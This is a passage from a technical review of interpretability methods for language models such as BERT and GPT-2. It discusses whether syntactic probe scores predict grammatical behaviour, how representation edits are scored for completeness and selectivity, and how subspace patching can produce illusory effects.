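Only the vector that repeats the attachment still has an excess. The test is strict because it also discounts whatever the attachment and the noun type have in common, which is why 0.69 falls to 0.33. For parse depth in BERT, the obvious baseline is the embedding layer, which contains each word's identity and position. The original test had the problem that true mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. Conditional probing avoids this because the loss of a particular family of probes depends on that difficulty.

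Nobody appears to have run this test on BERT's parse information. The Jabberwocky scores suggest that the "copies" are probably a mixture of syntax and cues to it. Probes lose some accuracy without word meaning, so part of what they detect is a cue to the tree, but when applied to BERT they keep a sizeable lead by one of the two measures. Conditioning can rule out only the cues that someone has thought of.

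The distinction matters especially for dropout probes, because a backup that is only a cue can produce a false positive, as in the earlier noun-type example.

### Do probe scores predict grammatical behaviour?

If probes detect the syntax that models rely on, models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 models with up to eight billion weights. The models included BERT's relatives RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, but not BERT itself. To measure grammatical mistakes, they used BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence.

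The study trained three syntactic probes on each model: the structural probe, a version that rotates the vector and then rescales each coordinate, and one that identifies each word's head. A control probe predicted the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. That distance has little to do with syntax, so if the control probe's performance predicted BLiMP scores as well as the syntactic probes' performance did, the link would more likely reflect the general quality of a model's vectors than syntax.

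None of the three syntactic probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. Models that scored ten points higher in UUAS on the structural probe scored an average of 1.3 points higher on BLiMP (p = 0.12). A ten-point difference on the head probe was associated with no increase in BLiMP accuracy. The structural probe's estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 32 models. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 3 points, so a modest relationship is still possible.

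Only one of the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP showed a significant link to a syntactic probe, namely agreement between a pronoun such as "themselves" and the noun it refers to. But the control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so a single correlation like this is weak evidence that syntax is responsible.

The researchers also asked whether models preferred the right verb form in the sentences where the structural probe found the critical edge, which is the link between the verb and the noun it must agree with. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", this edge links "aggravate" to "prints". In three of four difficult sets of sentences, the two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models, meaning that the probe found the edge and the model preferred the right form, or neither happened. This is about what chance would produce. If a probe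 finds the edge in 60% of sentences and the model independently prefers the right form in 60%, the outcomes match 52% of the time.

Redundancy could contribute to the disagreement. Models might encode the parse several times, and a probe might read a clean but unused copy in one model and the copy the model uses in another, so its score would be a poor guide to behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this, and they made no edits. It could be tested by training probes on different parts of each vector and checking whether some match the model's choices better than others.

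The bias towards nearby words is a simpler explanation for part of the result. In the example, "vase" is right next to the verb, the same arrangement that caused errors in the probes of Diego-Simón and colleagues. The model may represent the right link and predict the right verb while the probe attaches the verb to "vase". If so, a probe trained on more sentences with distant subjects should match the model's behaviour better, even if it reads the same part of the vector. A model can also predict the right verb form by tracking which noun is the subject, without representing the rest of the tree.

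Probe scores and behaviour also diverge in the wider literature. Of the 147 studies with probes that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, though journals and conferences may favour positive results. Success rates hardly varied between grammatical phenomena, whereas median accuracy on BLiMP, a behavioural benchmark, was above 85% for every type of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning.

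### Completeness and selectivity

Knowing what an edit did to the vector helps explain why it did or didn't change the model's output. Canby and colleagues use validation probes that played no part in making the edit to score its completeness and selectivity. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target property, and selectivity measures how far it left other properties unchanged.

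Both scores use the total variation distance, δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Let P̂ be the validation probe's output after the edit and P* the output that a perfect edit would produce. For a counterfactual edit, which replaces one value with another, P* gives the new value a probability of 1, and

completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

For a removal, P* gives all k values the same probability, and

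completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) · δ(P̂, P*)

The extra factor of 2 makes the scale run from 0 to 1 in both cases. If an edit should turn singular into plural and the probe then assigns plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the probe assigns singular a probability of 0.9 after a removal, δ is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Selectivity compares the output of a probe for some other property before the edit, P, with its output afterwards, P̂:

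selectivity = 1 − δ(P̂, P)/m

where m is the largest change possible from the starting point. If the probe was 80% sure that a nearby noun was plural and the edit makes it 50% sure, δ is 0.3, m is 0.8 and selectivity is 0.625. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2cs/(c + s), which stays low if either one is low. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, but its reliability is zero.

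The experiment used Wikipedia sentences with a masked verb. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", for example, the target was the number of "boy" and the other property was the number of "keys". The researchers tried six methods on BERT and picked the most reliable setting for each. These are the scores in the final layer:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
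| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Non-linear, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Non-linear, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Ravfogel and colleagues used the AlterRep edit on relative clauses. The three non-linear methods follow the gradient of a small neural network while keeping every coordinate within a set distance of its original value. RLACE chooses the directions to remove by training a probe and an eraser against each other.

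Non-linear edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep, a linear edit, overtook them only in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode grammatical number less linearly in its early and middle layers. If so, a linear edit that has no effect at layer 5 is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

AlterRep's counterfactual edits and INLP's removals give different results even though both methods use the same linear probes. The researchers' explanation is that no English sentence corresponds to a vector without grammatical number. The noun "boy" can become "boys", but there is no form in between, so validation probes may respond unpredictably to a vector that lacks number.

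A removal's target is also harder to hit than a counterfactual edit's. A counterfactual edit only has to move a vector far enough past a probe's boundary, while a removal has to put it on the boundary. Suppose a removal deletes all information about number, and the validation probe then gives every word an 80% probability of being singular. The removal's completeness would be only 0.4, even though no information about number is left. Refitting a probe on the erased vectors would show that the removal had worked. But a fixed probe is arguably a better stand-in for the model, because BERT's later layers aren't retrained on the erased vectors either.

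An edit can have a completeness of 1 without reaching every copy. For example, a validation probe might add up four equal copies. If all four are 1 and the edit changes two of them to −3, the sum falls from 4 to −4, and the probe predicts the new value with high confidence. A model that uses one of the two unedited copies would behave as before.

More complete edits generally had a larger effect on behaviour. BERT chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time before editing, and the wrong one nearly every time after most AlterRep edits. In the final layer, however, only the output step remains, so the encoding of number in the masked verb's vector is close to the choice between "lock" and "locks". The same experiment in an earlier layer would reveal more about how BERT uses the subject's number.

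### Unnatural vectors

Redundancy and unnatural vectors are overlapping explanations, because an edit that misses a copy leaves a vector whose copies disagree. In the earlier two-copy example, the least-squares probe's edit moved (1, 1) to (−1.20, 0.76). Neither value is extreme for its coordinate, but real vectors have nearly the same value in both. The difference between the two normally has a standard deviation of 0.32, so a difference of 1.96 is about six standard deviations out. The edit made with 40% dropout ended at (−1.16, −0.81), where the difference is about one standard deviation out.

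Training did not favour any particular way of handling contradictions between two copies of the parse. The model might use one copy, average the two, or do something unrelated to the parse. An edit that creates such a contradiction is therefore hard to interpret, whether or not the output changes.

An edited vector can be unlike real ones even when each coordinate is within its usual range. A better check measures its distance from real vectors, accounting for how the coordinates vary together. Researchers can also avoid constructing vectors by copying them from other sentences.

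### Dormant pathways

Researchers often copy only part of a vector from one sentence to another, which they call subspace patching. If h_A and h_B are the vectors from two runs and v is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

so that the second run gets the first run's value along v and keeps everything else. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as intended even if the model never uses v to carry the information.

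Their smallest example is a network that turns a number x into the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and then outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so its output is x. Only the third coordinate carries x to the output. The first varies with x but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could change the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

Patching from x = −1 into x = 1 along the direction halfway between the first two coordinates, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the vector from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1). The output changes from 1 to 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the same result as patching the third coordinate. This happens because the disconnected first coordinate differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the dormant second coordinate.

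The disconnected coordinate in this example is a redundant copy that the model does not use. Redundancy can therefore cause false negatives, because editing only an unused copy has no effect, and also false positives, because an edit that mixes an unused copy with a dormant direction can change the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the smallest GPT-2, on texts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. In the hidden layer of one feed-forward network, patching along the direction DAS found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the entire hidden layer strengthened the preference by 8%. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction,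 the reduction fell to 13.5%. If the direction had carried the signal the model uses, removing that part should have made little difference.

That hidden layer has 3,072 coordinates, which the network then compresses into 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected. The BERT edits described earlier change the residual stream instead, where the researchers expect fewer illusions. Probes trained only to predict a property are also less likely than DAS to find dormant directions, because a direction that never varies doesn't help with prediction. They can still have small weights along dormant directions, left over from the random start of training, and a gradient edit would change the representation along those directions too.

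The distinction between the illusory direction and the working one depends partly on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the working one. Tanyel and Ayvaz also mention a published reply arguing that such effects can still be meaningful.

Directions trained to have an effect may also fit their training sentences too closely. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, compared DAS with patching of whole components on sentences where a word such as "who" fills a gap later in the sentence. In Pythia-1B, a direction trained with DAS failed on sentences with new words and templates, while patching, which involves no training, gave consistent results. Patching pointed to three attention heads, and strengthening them improved accuracy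 on most of the related BLiMP tests that still had room for improvement and on some other types of syntax. This is a more direct link to behaviour than a correlation between probe scores and accuracy.

### Patching the whole vector

Patching a word's entire vector, which means replacing it with one from another sentence, changes every copy of the information it contains and uses a vector that the model itself produced. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose this as a baseline for trained directions. They prove that if a vector is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must push the output the other way. In the GPT-2 example, one part has an effect of 46.7% and the whole has an effect of −8%, so the rest has an effect of roughly −55%.

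Such cases are common. Across six small models, patching whole vectors had no clear effect at 4,630 combinations of a layer and a region of the sentence. A direction trained with DAS had a clear effect at 4,300 of these. The check compares only the sizes of effects, so it would miss the illusory direction in the toy network, which has exactly the same effect as the whole vector. In GPT-2's residual stream, a direction that Makelov and colleagues judged faithful to the model's computation had a larger effect than the whole vector, 140.7% against 123.6%.

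Together, a whole-vector patch and an edit made through a probe narrow down the explanations considerably:

| Whole-vector patch | Edit through a probe | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the output | Changes the output | The model uses the property, or a correlate that both change |
| Changes the output | No effect | The edit missed a copy, or the patch changed some other property |
| No effect | Changes the output | Dormant pathway or unnatural vector |
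| No effect | No effect | The model doesn't use the property here, or recovers it from other words |

The second row shows the pattern expected when redundancy causes a false negative. This interpretation requires the two sentences to differ as little as possible apart from the property.

Both parses of an ambiguous sentence have the same words, so running BERT again can't supply the vectors for the other parse. The closest substitute is a pair of sentences in which a later word settles the parse. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green", the relative clause describes the cabinet, but changing "was" to "were" makes it describe the keys. Because BERT uses context from both directions, the vectors of the earlier words can reflect this difference. Copying those vectors from one version to the other, while leaving the verb's vector unchanged, would test whether BERT uses the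 attachment they encode. The verb's vector would still indicate the original parse, so if the copying had no effect, BERT might have relied on the verb.

### Starting from the encoding the model uses

Most of these problems arise because researchers train a probe first and only then ask whether the model uses the information the probe detected. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, instead start with subject-verb agreement, a task that BERT cannot do without grammatical number, and look for the encoding of number that BERT uses for it.

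The order matters when there are several copies. Canby and colleagues count an edit as complete if a validation probe decodes the new value, even if the copy it decodes has no influence on the verb. A usage-based search counts an encoding only if interfering with it affects agreement, which excludes unused copies from the start. The search can still miss an encoding if BERT has another encoding that can take over, because interfering with either one alone would then change nothing. It also needs the other checks, since an intervention that disrupts agreement may do so by damaging something else.

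Grammatical number suits this approach because it has only two values and one task clearly depends on it. A parse tree has many possible values, and no single task requires all of it. Researchers could study how the model encodes one attachment at a time, using a question such as "Who had the telescope?" as the task. They would first have to show that the model cannot answer the question from word meaning or word order alone.
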